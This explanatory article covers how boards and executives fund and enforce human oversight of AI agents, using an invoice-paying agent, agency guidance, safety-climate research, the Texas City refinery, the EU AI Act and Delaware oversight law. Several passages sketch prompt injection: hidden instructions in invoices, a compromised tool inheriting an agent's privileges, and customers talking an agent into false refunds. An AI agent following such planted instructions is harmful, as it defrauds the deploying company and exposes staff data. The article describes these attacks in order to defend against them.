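# Board and executive commitment to human oversight of AI agents, and how it is funded and shown

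## AI agents, the controls on them, and who decides in a company

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, sort support requests and handle paperwork. Human oversight of an agent means that named people can understand, check, correct and stop what it does. Those people need time, equipment and authority, which the company's board of directors and senior executives provide. The quality of oversight therefore depends partly on decisions about budgets and jobs, often made by people who will never use the software.

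### From a chatbot to an agent

An employee at a company that receives 400 supplier invoices a week can paste one into a chatbot and ask how much is due and when. The chatbot returns a few lines of text. The employee may notice if the text is wrong, and either way a person still has to enter the payment in the bank's system.

Suppose the company connects the same kind of model to its invoice mailbox, supplier records, ledger and a tool that sends payments, with a standing instruction to pay valid invoices on time. When an invoice arrives, the model makes a plan, calls a tool to look up the matching purchase order and compares the two amounts. It then calls other tools to record the invoice and pay it, using the result of each step in the next, until the invoice is settled or the system hands it to a person. The model may be no more capable than the one in the chatbot, but its output now moves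 money. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, highlights the same difference, noting that agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

The connection also lets outsiders influence the model. They write the invoices, which the model reads as text. A fraudster can hide instructions in an invoice, and the model may follow them. This technique is known as prompt injection.

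There is no agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two things that people often confuse. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is how far the agent can choose its own way to a goal. For example, an invoice agent that is allowed to read everything but not to make payments has a small action-space, even if it plans freely.

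Autonomy depends in part on how closely people are involved, and IMDA describes four arrangements. In the first, the agent proposes and a person reviews and approves every action, so it is hardly an agent under the definition used here. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and a person can step in at any time. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or after a failure, for example when a payment exceeds a set amount. In the fourth, people watch the agent or audit its work afterwards. Most of the labour saving presumably comes from the third and fourth arrangements, where staff also see the least of what the agent does.

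### Three controls

A company can control such an agent with an oversight checkpoint, segmentation and a shutdown capability. The invoice agent needs all three, because each does not stop some kind of failure that another would.

An *oversight checkpoint* is a point in an agent's work at which a person must review or approve it before the agent may continue. Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve any payment above $5,000 and any payment to a bank account the supplier has not used before. A fraudster sends a convincing invoice for $40,000 with new bank details. The agent prepares the payment but holds it for approval, and the clerk rings the supplier. Narrower access would not have helped, since paying invoices is what the agent has permission to do. An off switch would not have helped either, because the money would have been sent before anyone thought of using it.

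*Segmentation* means dividing networks, data and credentials so that an agent can reach only what its task needs and a failure stays in one part. The invoice agent's login lets it open one mailbox, read supplier records but not edit them, and pay from one account. If an invoice contains hidden instructions for the model to collect the staff's bank details and email them to a stranger, the clerk will not see the attempt, because the clerk checks only payments. The theft still fails because the agent's login cannot open the payroll files.

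A *shutdown capability* is the tested technical means to halt an agent and cut its access. Suppose a faulty update causes the agent to pay every invoice twice. The invoices average $900 and none exceeds $5,000, and every payment goes from the permitted account to a known supplier. Neither of the other controls blocks these payments, and after a week the company has overpaid by $360,000. Somebody has to be able to stop the agent on the first morning. Halting the program is not enough, because payments already in the bank's queue will still go out, and anyone who has copied the agent's login can still use it.

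In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because instructions given to the model "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". An instruction telling the model to ask before it pays more than $5,000 is therefore a much weaker checkpoint than a payment system that rejects the transfer until a clerk has signed it off.

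IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale, and one of its case studies shows how a company might decide what people should review. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company first scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix before anything runs. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes. Dayos sells the platform that the agent runs on, and IMDA's account contains no error rates, so the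 case illustrates the method but does not show how well it works. Companies can still apply the method to other tasks. An outgoing payment, for example, is hard to reverse, so it would need much closer oversight than a password reset.

### Who decides what

The *board* consists of the directors who appoint the chief executive, approve strategy and major budgets, and supervise management. Directors meet at intervals and do not set approval thresholds for each agent, but they can decide how much risk the company will accept. Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a guide for Australian directors from the law firm MinterEllison, suggest starting with "bright lines", things that no agent may ever do independently, such as irreversible or high-value transactions above a defined threshold. The board in the invoice case might rule that no agent may release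 more than $50,000 without a person's approval. That decision also bears on the directors' legal duties. The board would then approve the budget for the large items, such as rebuilding the payment system to enforce the rule.

*Senior management* means the chief executive and the executives who run the company and allocate its money and staff. They provide the working hours and equipment needed to apply the board's limit, such as time for clerks to check invoices, engineers to set up separate logins, and a yearly test of the shutdown. They can also weaken the limit without breaching it. If two clerks have to get through 600 approvals a day, the company still formally has a checkpoint, but the clerks have little time to check each one.

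Below them, each agent needs a named owner who answers for it. For the invoice agent, this would naturally be the head of accounts payable. Another law firm, CMS, summarises Singapore's framework in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* as tying an agent to a human user or department that authorises its actions. A named person seems better than a department, where everyone can assume a colleague is dealing with the problem.

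The agent's owner should not be the only person who checks the controls on it. A head of accounts payable is likely to be judged on cost and on paying invoices on time, so they have reasons to keep the agent running. Security staff test whether the segmentation holds and whether the shutdown works. Internal auditors check whether the clerks actually reviewed what they approved, and they need to be able to report to the board without going through the owner.

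This division of labour rests on a distinction between responsibility and accountability. Here, being responsible means having to do a piece of work, and being accountable means having to answer for the result. The clerk is responsible for reviewing the $40,000 invoice. If the company pays it wrongly, the head of accounts payable is accountable and has to explain what happened and put it right. Many people can share responsibility, and a company can hand much of the work to software. But it cannot hand over accountability, because an agent has no job to lose and no standing before a board or a court. IMDA states as a rule that humans must remain accountable.

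Large companies do not seem to concentrate accountability for AI much. In April and May, KPMG (2026) surveyed 204 executives and business leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and reports that ownership of AI outcomes is spread across senior leadership. The finding concerns AI in general rather than agents. It could mean that many executives take an interest in AI, but one would also expect it in companies where no particular person has to explain errors such as double payments.

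Outside suppliers also affect how an agent behaves. The *developer* is the company that builds an AI model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system to use. Our invoice company is a deployer, and it probably rents its model from a developer that can change the model's behaviour with an update. Bengio and colleagues write that cloud platforms and open-source projects also share the work of managing an agent's risks, and conclude that none of these parties can make agents reliable alone.

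### The guidance of six cyber security agencies

Governments have begun to advise companies on how to handle AI agents. On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is general and not binding.

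The agencies sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. One of their hypothetical scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Staff review its permissions only at the start, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the logs show it as permitted activity by a trusted agent.

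The agencies' recommendations cover the three controls. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. Requests to delete logs should wait for a human reviewer. The agencies want high-risk agents kept in separate domains and unable to write to the logs that record their actions. Staff should be able to interrupt a running task, and agents should stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. Companies should first ask whether a simpler solution, or dropping the process altogether, would be better. If they do use agents, they should begin with little access and extend it in stages.

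The first of these recommendations, read strictly, would let the invoice agent read invoices but not pay them. Yet the agencies also describe safeguards for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents to agree and a human to approve. They appear to expect many organisations to go further than the advice allows.

The document ends with the advice that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In most companies, only senior management or the board could decide to give up efficiency in this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies and to train their staff, but they do not say what leaders should spend or how many reviewers an agent needs.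 A company could therefore follow the advice on risk ownership by naming one person in a policy without giving that person any staff.

### How many companies run agents

The best recent figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report on the consultancy McKinsey's May and June survey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, and an organisation counted even if it was scaling agents in only one function.

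A stricter test gave a lower figure in a survey by Deloitte, another consultancy. It asked 501 senior leaders of US companies between April and June, and only 15% had reached what it calls scaled, orchestrated deployments of several agents, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Neither figure measures how often a person approves what the agents do. A study of large US companies by the research firm PYMNTS is closer to that question. It found that 89% use agents in some form, but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. An invoice agent that also makes the payment may therefore still be the exception.

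In Deloitte's US survey, 61% of leaders believed that agents would run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030, and 16% said their processes were ready for that now. In a separate Deloitte study, which News Anyway also cites, 21% of 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries said their organisation had a mature model for governing agents.

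## What leadership commitment means and why oversight depends on it

Leadership commitment means that the board and senior management give resources and authority to human oversight and maintain both even when that requires sacrifices. The resources are mostly staff time and money. Authority is the right to use them even when others want the agent to keep running. For example, a clerk with authority can refuse a payment that a supplier is demanding over the phone, without being overruled.

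In a quiet month, giving clerks time to check and the authority to say no shows little commitment, because the company gives nothing up. Suppose it is the last week of the quarter, 3,000 invoices are waiting, and the finance director wants them paid by Friday. The clerks' checks are now delaying payment. If the clerks still have time to check and can still say no, the company's leaders are committed. If someone raises the approval threshold from $5,000 to $50,000 "until things calm down", the leaders were committed only while the checks didn't delay work.

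### What commitment is not

A board can sign an AI policy in one meeting. The policy is useful because staff can cite it when they object to a shortcut, but it does not pay for anyone's time.

Leadership commitment is also different from personal conviction. One chief executive may worry a great deal about rogue agents and still leave two clerks with 600 approvals a day. Another may think the risks are exaggerated but pay for enough reviewers because a large customer insists. Only the second is committed to oversight, because reviewers need enough time to check each approval. Motive still helps predict what happens next, since the second executive may cut the reviewers if the customer leaves.

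Legal accountability can exist without commitment. A director may have to answer for an agent's payments without having spent any time or money on controlling them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), distinguishes an oversight role that someone carries out from one that is "merely formally assigned". The law can hold a person accountable in either case.

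Workplace culture is what employees habitually do and expect of each other. Leaders influence it, but it can differ for a while from what they support. For example, conscientious clerks may check invoices properly in unpaid overtime for months before they give up.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a chief executive pays for a team of six to review a new customer-service agent. A week before launch, the team finds that customers can talk the agent into refunding purchases they never made, and it asks for a month's delay. The chief executive launches on time. This breaks the company's commitment if the team had the right to block a launch, but not if the company had only promised to hear its advice. Either way, one overruling is weak evidence of poor commitment. Someone has to weigh the risk of fraud against a month's sales, and a review team that always gets its way is in effect running the company.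 A chief executive who writes down the reasons for launching and caps refunds at $50 until the team has finished has kept more of the commitment than one who tells the team to stop looking for problems.

Suppose a board orders human review of every payment above $5,000 but approves no extra staff. The existing clerks have the authority to review payments but not the time, so within a few weeks they will probably be approving them in batches. The order is not commitment, even if the minutes document it well. It would become commitment if management let the agent process only as many invoices as the clerks can check. The company would spend no new money, but it would be committing a resource by giving up output.

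A small firm may have no budget for oversight, but its owner can still show commitment. For example, the owner of a five-person wholesaler learns from the bank that the firm's agent has paid a fake supplier, switches the agent off and goes back to doing the invoices in the evenings. The firm has no policy or review team, but the owner had the authority to stop the agent, used it, and now gives up evenings as a result. As long as the agent stays off when the invoices pile up, this is commitment. It is also a costly signal, an action that someone without the intent would find too burdensome. However, the owner has avoided the risk without learning to oversee an agent, so the firm will face the question of oversight again if it ever switches one on.

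### The argument from incentives

It is not obvious that any of this has to come from the top. The people who build and run an agent know it best, and they might simply look after it well. The argument that oversight depends on leaders goes as follows:

1. Oversight costs money, time and output.
2. The team that pays for it gains little, because most of the losses it avoids would fall on others or come later.
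3. Only people above that team can change its budget and deadlines.
4. So oversight lasts only if those people commit to it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer for the invoice agent costs $80,000 a year and prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a 2% chance each year and would cost $10 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year, so the reviewer is well worth the money. But the accounts payable department would bear only 10% of the loss, while the rest of the company would bear 50%, and suppliers and employees whose data leaked would bear 40%. The department would therefore be spending $80,000 a year to avoid an expected $20,000 in losses, and a manager who looks only at the department's budget will not hire the reviewer. The company as a whole would avoid an expected $120,000 a year in losses, which is more than the reviewer costs, so its leaders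 should fund the position.

The problem is worse because the disaster may not happen for years. At 2% a year, the chance of avoiding it for five years is about 90%. A manager who expects to move on after three years can cut the reviewer, report the saving each year and very likely never see the consequences.

### How well each step holds up

Oversight can be inexpensive. An engineer can spend an afternoon setting the payment system to hold any transfer to a new bank account, and the setting then works every night at no further cost. Baum and colleagues give a more general version of this idea, using the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If the researcher approved each one, she would lose the time she hoped to save. Baum and colleagues propose that people set the rules, limits and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then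 inspect its logs and revise the rules.

This reduces the cost a good deal, and companies should do the cheap things first. But someone still has to write the rules, read the logs and ring the supplier when a payment is on hold. People waiting for delayed payments will also ask for exceptions to a safe default, so it takes authority to keep the setting on. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, Sharma tells boards to accept slower agents in return for points where a person must authorise high-stakes actions, though he does not estimate how much slower the agents would be.

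A team does gain from checking an agent's work when mistakes are common. If the agent pays invoices twice, suppliers and the bank will call within days, and the head of accounts payable will want a check without any encouragement from the board. The team gains little when losses are rare, or when they fall on other departments or outsiders. The consultancy Thoughtworks, which advises companies on such projects and so has an interest in them going ahead, suggests that leaders count the cost of controls in an agent's business case from the start. This is sensible because the project that expects the savings then also pays for the reviewer. But a team that wants its project approved has a strong reason to leave the cost out, so the executives who approve business cases would have to insist on including it.

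People outside the company can also change a team's budget. A regulator can require human approval, an insurer can refuse to cover payments that nobody checked, and a customer can write a shutdown test into a contract. This pressure may get results even where no director cares about oversight, but it works by giving leaders a reason to act, so it is more a source of commitment than a replacement for it. When an insurer sets such a condition, for example, the finance director still decides whether to hire reviewers, pay a higher premium, or claim to comply without proper checks.

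Outside pressure is necessary when oversight would benefit everyone overall but cost the company more than it saves the company. In the example above, the company avoids $120,000 of expected loss a year. If the reviewer cost $150,000, well-informed leaders who cared only about the company would refuse to pay, even though everyone together would be $50,000 better off with the reviewer. The argument from incentives therefore applies to leaders as well as to departments, which people who make the argument sometimes overlook.

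Finally, leaders may pay for controls that do not work. Baum and colleagues describe human oversight as empirically fragile even for systems that make one decision at a time, because attention drifts and people get used to oddities. A board can hire more reviewers who then approve cases without checking them. So commitment is not enough for good oversight. Nor is it always necessary, since an inexpensive default that inconveniences nobody may survive under indifferent leaders. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that expensive oversight against rare losses, or losses to outsiders, will not last unless leaders keep funding it.

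### What research on industrial safety found

Industrial safety researchers have studied a similar question for decades. They measure *safety climate*, which is how employees perceive their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. One part of it is management commitment, the extent to which employees think managers value safety and act to support it. Researchers use questionnaires to measure this perception, which is different from the resources and authority in the definition above. Employees will presumably rate managers highly if they see them provide safety equipment and move deadlines, but they might also do so after hearing a good speech.

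*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of workplaces such as steel mills, hospitals, fishing boats and shops. It excluded driving accidents and corrected for measurement error. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A negative correlation between management commitment and accidents means workplaces with more commitment had fewer accidents.

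| Management commitment and... | Compared across | Correlation | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | Individuals | .40 | 12 samples, 5,823 people |
| Safe behaviour | Groups | .51 | 4 samples, 233 groups |
| Accidents and injuries | Individuals | −.21 | 7 samples, 3,222 people |
| Accidents and injuries | Groups | −.36 | 3 samples, 80 groups |

By the usual rule of thumb, a correlation of −.21 is weak and −.36 is moderate. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 4% for individuals and 13% for groups. Accidents depend heavily on luck, so a very high correlation is unlikely. The relationship with behaviour is much stronger, and managers can influence behaviour more directly.

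Other parts of safety climate had correlations with accidents across groups that were similar in size. The correlation was −.46 for the way companies select, train and reward staff, −.38 for safety systems such as hazard management, and .33 for work pressure. Each figure comes from three samples, so their order means little. Still, leaders pay for training, equipment and reasonable deadlines, which fits the idea that commitment consists mainly of resources.

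None of this proves that commitment prevents accidents. Workers who have seen no accidents for a year may conclude that their managers must care about safety, in which case the accident record causes the perception. Beus (2016) notes in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that researchers have often compared safety climate with injuries that happened before anyone measured the climate. Christian and colleagues limit their causal claims because only 12 of the 90 studies they used followed workplaces over time. Commitment and low accident rates may also share a cause. A profitable company can afford both modern machines and patient managers, and the machines may be the main reason it has fewer accidents.

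Having the same employees supply both halves of the correlation seems to be a smaller problem than it looks. Among the individual-level measures of behaviour and accidents, 92% were self-reports, and a worker in a bad mood may complain about both the managers and the injuries. But across groups, overall safety climate correlated at −.42 with medical and official accident records and only −.21 with accidents that employees reported themselves, although the lower figure comes from just two samples. Under-reporting could even hide part of the relationship. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites earlier research that linked a poor safety climate to under-reporting of accidents, which would make bad workplaces look safer than they are.

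*An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, a more recent study of US fire departments, found a similar pattern. Its first survey wave covered 17,627 people in 275 departments. Each extra point on the management commitment score was linked to about 2% lower odds of a reported injury in the past year, and each extra point for supervisor support to about 5% lower odds. How much a 2% difference per point matters depends on how far apart the scores of good and bad departments are. The larger figure for supervisors is plausible, since firefighters see their supervisor every shift and may never meet the people who set the budget.

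Management commitment probably does some good, but these studies cannot show how much. They also mostly concern common, fairly small accidents, and a company can have few of these while heading for a very large one.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. Liquid spilled into a 1950s disposal system and shot out of a stack into the open air, where the vapour caught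 fire, most likely from an idling pickup truck. The dead were all contractors working in and around trailers that BP had put as close as 121 feet from the disposal drum.

Many of the causes lay in earlier decisions about money. Amoco, the previous owner, had cut the refinery's fixed costs by 52% between 1992 and 1999. After the two companies merged, BP set targets to cut the budget by a further 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. The operators on the unit had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the old stack to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option.

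BP executives in London had seen a 2002 study that raised serious concerns about a major accident at the site and recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. Most of that money was for infrastructure such as tanks and docks, so it might not have prevented this explosion. But the study also found overdue inspections and unreliable instruments, and the agency concluded that BP did not adequately correct the problems. The agency's chairwoman, Carolyn Merritt, said that at least one member of BP's executive board had received such reports, according to CBS News.

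The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's directors did not effectively oversee safety culture or major accident prevention, and that no director was responsible for checking whether the prevention programmes worked. The information reaching senior leaders was also poor. A 2004 report to the chief executive described real advances in safety across the refining business but left out three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

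BP's group safety policy contained 91 mandatory expectations, and a separate standard dealt with catastrophic releases. In 2004 the refinery expanded a programme in which people watched colleagues at work and commented on unsafe habits, and they recorded 48,000 observations that year. The programme did not usually examine equipment or management decisions. In the refinery's bonus scheme, cost counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure in 2003–2004 was the rate of personal injuries, which was very low. BP's leaders were funding the observation programme and tracking the injury rate, but neither had much to do with whether a tower would overflow.

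The case closely fits the argument from incentives. Each year's savings were visible at once, while the damage built up slowly. Because of the merger, a different company owned the refinery by the time it exploded. The people who died worked for contractors. The case also shows how weak outside pressure can be. In 1992 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. It fined BP $21 million only after the explosion.

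One accident is not enough to estimate how much a given budget cut raises the risk. Investigators looked for failings at BP because they knew the accident had happened, and many companies cut budgets without killing anyone. An independent panel found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one of them had this disaster. BP said it disagreed with parts of the agency's report but did not explain which (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). The case can still show how a large company with policies, audits and a safety budget may fail to give the people in charge of a dangerous process what they need.

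### How far this carries over to AI agents

The safety-climate findings apply to the people around an agent more than to the agent. In the model that Christian and colleagues tested, a good climate goes with more knowledge and motivation, these go with safer behaviour, and safer behaviour goes with fewer accidents. Clerks who review payments could respond in the same way. If managers praise one for stopping a doubtful transfer, the others will probably check more carefully. The invoice agent does not respond to the climate in this way, and leaders affect it only through the people who control its permissions, limits and off switch.

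Workers in a steel mill also have their own reason to be careful, because they are the ones who get hurt, whereas a clerk who approves a fraudulent invoice is not injured. It is hard to say whether leaders therefore matter more for agents than for machinery, since staff have less self-interest in being careful, or whether their encouragement will achieve less than it did in the mill.

The lesson about measurement seems to carry over best from Texas City. A company can report that its agent makes very few payment errors, just as the refinery reported very few injuries, and learn almost nothing about whether an attacker could use the agent to empty an account. EHS Today's *CSB* reported that Merritt wanted boards to give process safety the same attention, investment and scrutiny as financial controls. Oversight of an agent that makes payments is almost a financial control itself.

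Repairing an old refinery takes hundreds of millions of dollars and many years, while the invoice company could separate its agent's logins in a few weeks and switch the agent off in minutes, so expense is a weaker excuse for inaction. But software controls can also be lost faster than a refinery deteriorates. BP had almost three years between the 2002 study and the explosion. An employee under pressure can widen an agent's access in an afternoon, and a board that reviews the subject once a year may not hear about it until the next review.

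## What law and standards require of boards and executives

Few AI laws mention boards of directors. Most impose duties on the company and leave its leaders to decide who carries them out and how much to spend. Company law and financial regulation can make directors and executives personally liable, but judges and legislators developed both without AI agents in mind.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so the invoice agent probably falls outside these duties. If the same company also uses an agent that reads job applications and rejects the weakest, that agent is high-risk.

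The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For the hiring agent, a safe state would presumably mean that no more rejections go out, including those already in the email queue.

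The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring leadership commitment, since a recruiter, for example, can hardly oversee an agent without time and equipment. The article's next paragraph, however, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

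Suppose the hiring agent rejects 3,000 applicants a day, and one trained recruiter with the authority to overrule it checks all the rejections in an eight-hour shift. The recruiter has 9.6 seconds for each. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time or sample size, so a regulator could argue that the recruiter lacks the necessary support, and the company could answer that the Act only requires oversight in proportion to the risk and that checking a sample would be enough.

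The law sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one use of AI, which is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer or anyone else acts on it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers requiring two people disproportionate.

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk, even when staff use it as instructed, must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty rests on the company as a whole. If nobody in the recruitment department has the authority to switch the agent off, the company may be in breach while its managers are still deciding who can.

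The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There is also a grace period for existing systems. If one unit of a system is lawfully on the market or in use before the relevant date, providers can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore buy a hiring agent in 2028 whose provider never had to design it for human oversight, although frequent software changes may soon end the exemption.

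National authorities will supervise most deployers. The European Commission's AI Office will supervise a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model it runs on. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

A weaker duty does apply to the invoice company. The Act used to require every provider and deployer to ensure, as far as it could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Since July, they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and no company has to guarantee a specific level of it. Sending clerks a short training video is probably enough. Legislators made the change because they considered the original duty too burdensome, particularly for small firms.

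### The code for developers of the most advanced models

The Act has separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help these developers comply. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

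Commitment 8 of that chapter is more explicit about leaders than anything in the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy from a non-profit that works on AI risk, contains the full text. Signatories must define who is responsible for managing serious risks at every level of the company. They can satisfy this part of the commitment with four appointments:

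- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not be in charge of research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate.

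The invoice company needed the same separation between the head of accounts payable and the people who check the agent. A small company can simplify the arrangement, for example by making one director responsible for oversight.

Under the commitment, a signatory's management bodies must also oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. Computing power matters because researchers who test a model need the same chips that the company could use to train or sell it. The amounts must be "appropriate" to the risks, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing them. A company therefore can't give the testers nothing, but it could claim to comply whether it gives them 1% of its chips or 10%.

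Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Future of Life Institute's copy says this might include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, staff having room to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. As with the safety-climate questionnaires, employees' answers may reflect what leaders say rather than what they do.

In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They set no comparable figure for the companies the unit would supervise, perhaps because those companies vary so much in size and because the chairs needed them to sign.

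Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, but the European Union notes that adherence does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A developer that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

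### Two voluntary standards

Companies outside these rules often turn to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It lists outcomes an organisation should achieve. Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation has mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and staff understand who is responsible for using them. The invoice company would meet MANAGE 2.4 if a named person could switch off the agent on the morning it starts paying invoices twice.

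Another item in the framework, MANAGE 2.1, recommends that organisations consider the resources they need to manage AI risks, along with alternatives that do not use AI. Considering resources does not mean providing them, so a finance director who considers hiring two reviewers and decides against it has arguably done what the framework recommends. Nobody enforces the framework, although a customer can write it into a contract.

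ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is stricter. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks that control how an organisation uses AI. Top management must demonstrate leadership and commitment, including by making sure the system has the resources it needs. A separate clause requires the organisation to determine and provide those resources. Top management must also review the system at planned intervals, using information such as audit results and records of what went wrong, and decide on improvements.

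This comes close to the definition of leadership commitment, and organisations that want a certificate have to convince an outside auditor. An auditor who finds that reviewers have a backlog of 2,000 cases can ask why management thinks the resources are sufficient. But the organisation sets its own objectives and decides which parts of the business the certificate covers, so the invoice company could certify its customer-service chatbot and leave out the agent that moves money. The organisation also pays the auditor and can give up the certificate if the requirements become inconvenient.

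### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Around two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies by revenue are incorporated in Delaware, so the state's courts decide what their directors owe them. The directors' duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that gave shareholders no money, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them important information.

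In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can breach their duty of oversight by completely failing to set up any system of reporting or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job.

Bad faith is hard to prove because an honest attempt is a defence even when the result is poor. A board that hears one weak presentation a year on its AI agents has made some attempt. Before shareholders can question directors under oath, they also have to describe specific facts about what the directors knew, so they depend largely on minutes and other records that the company wrote. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders usually have to show that the current board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Delaware sets this high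 standard partly because it lets companies protect their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and partly because almost any board looks negligent after a disaster.

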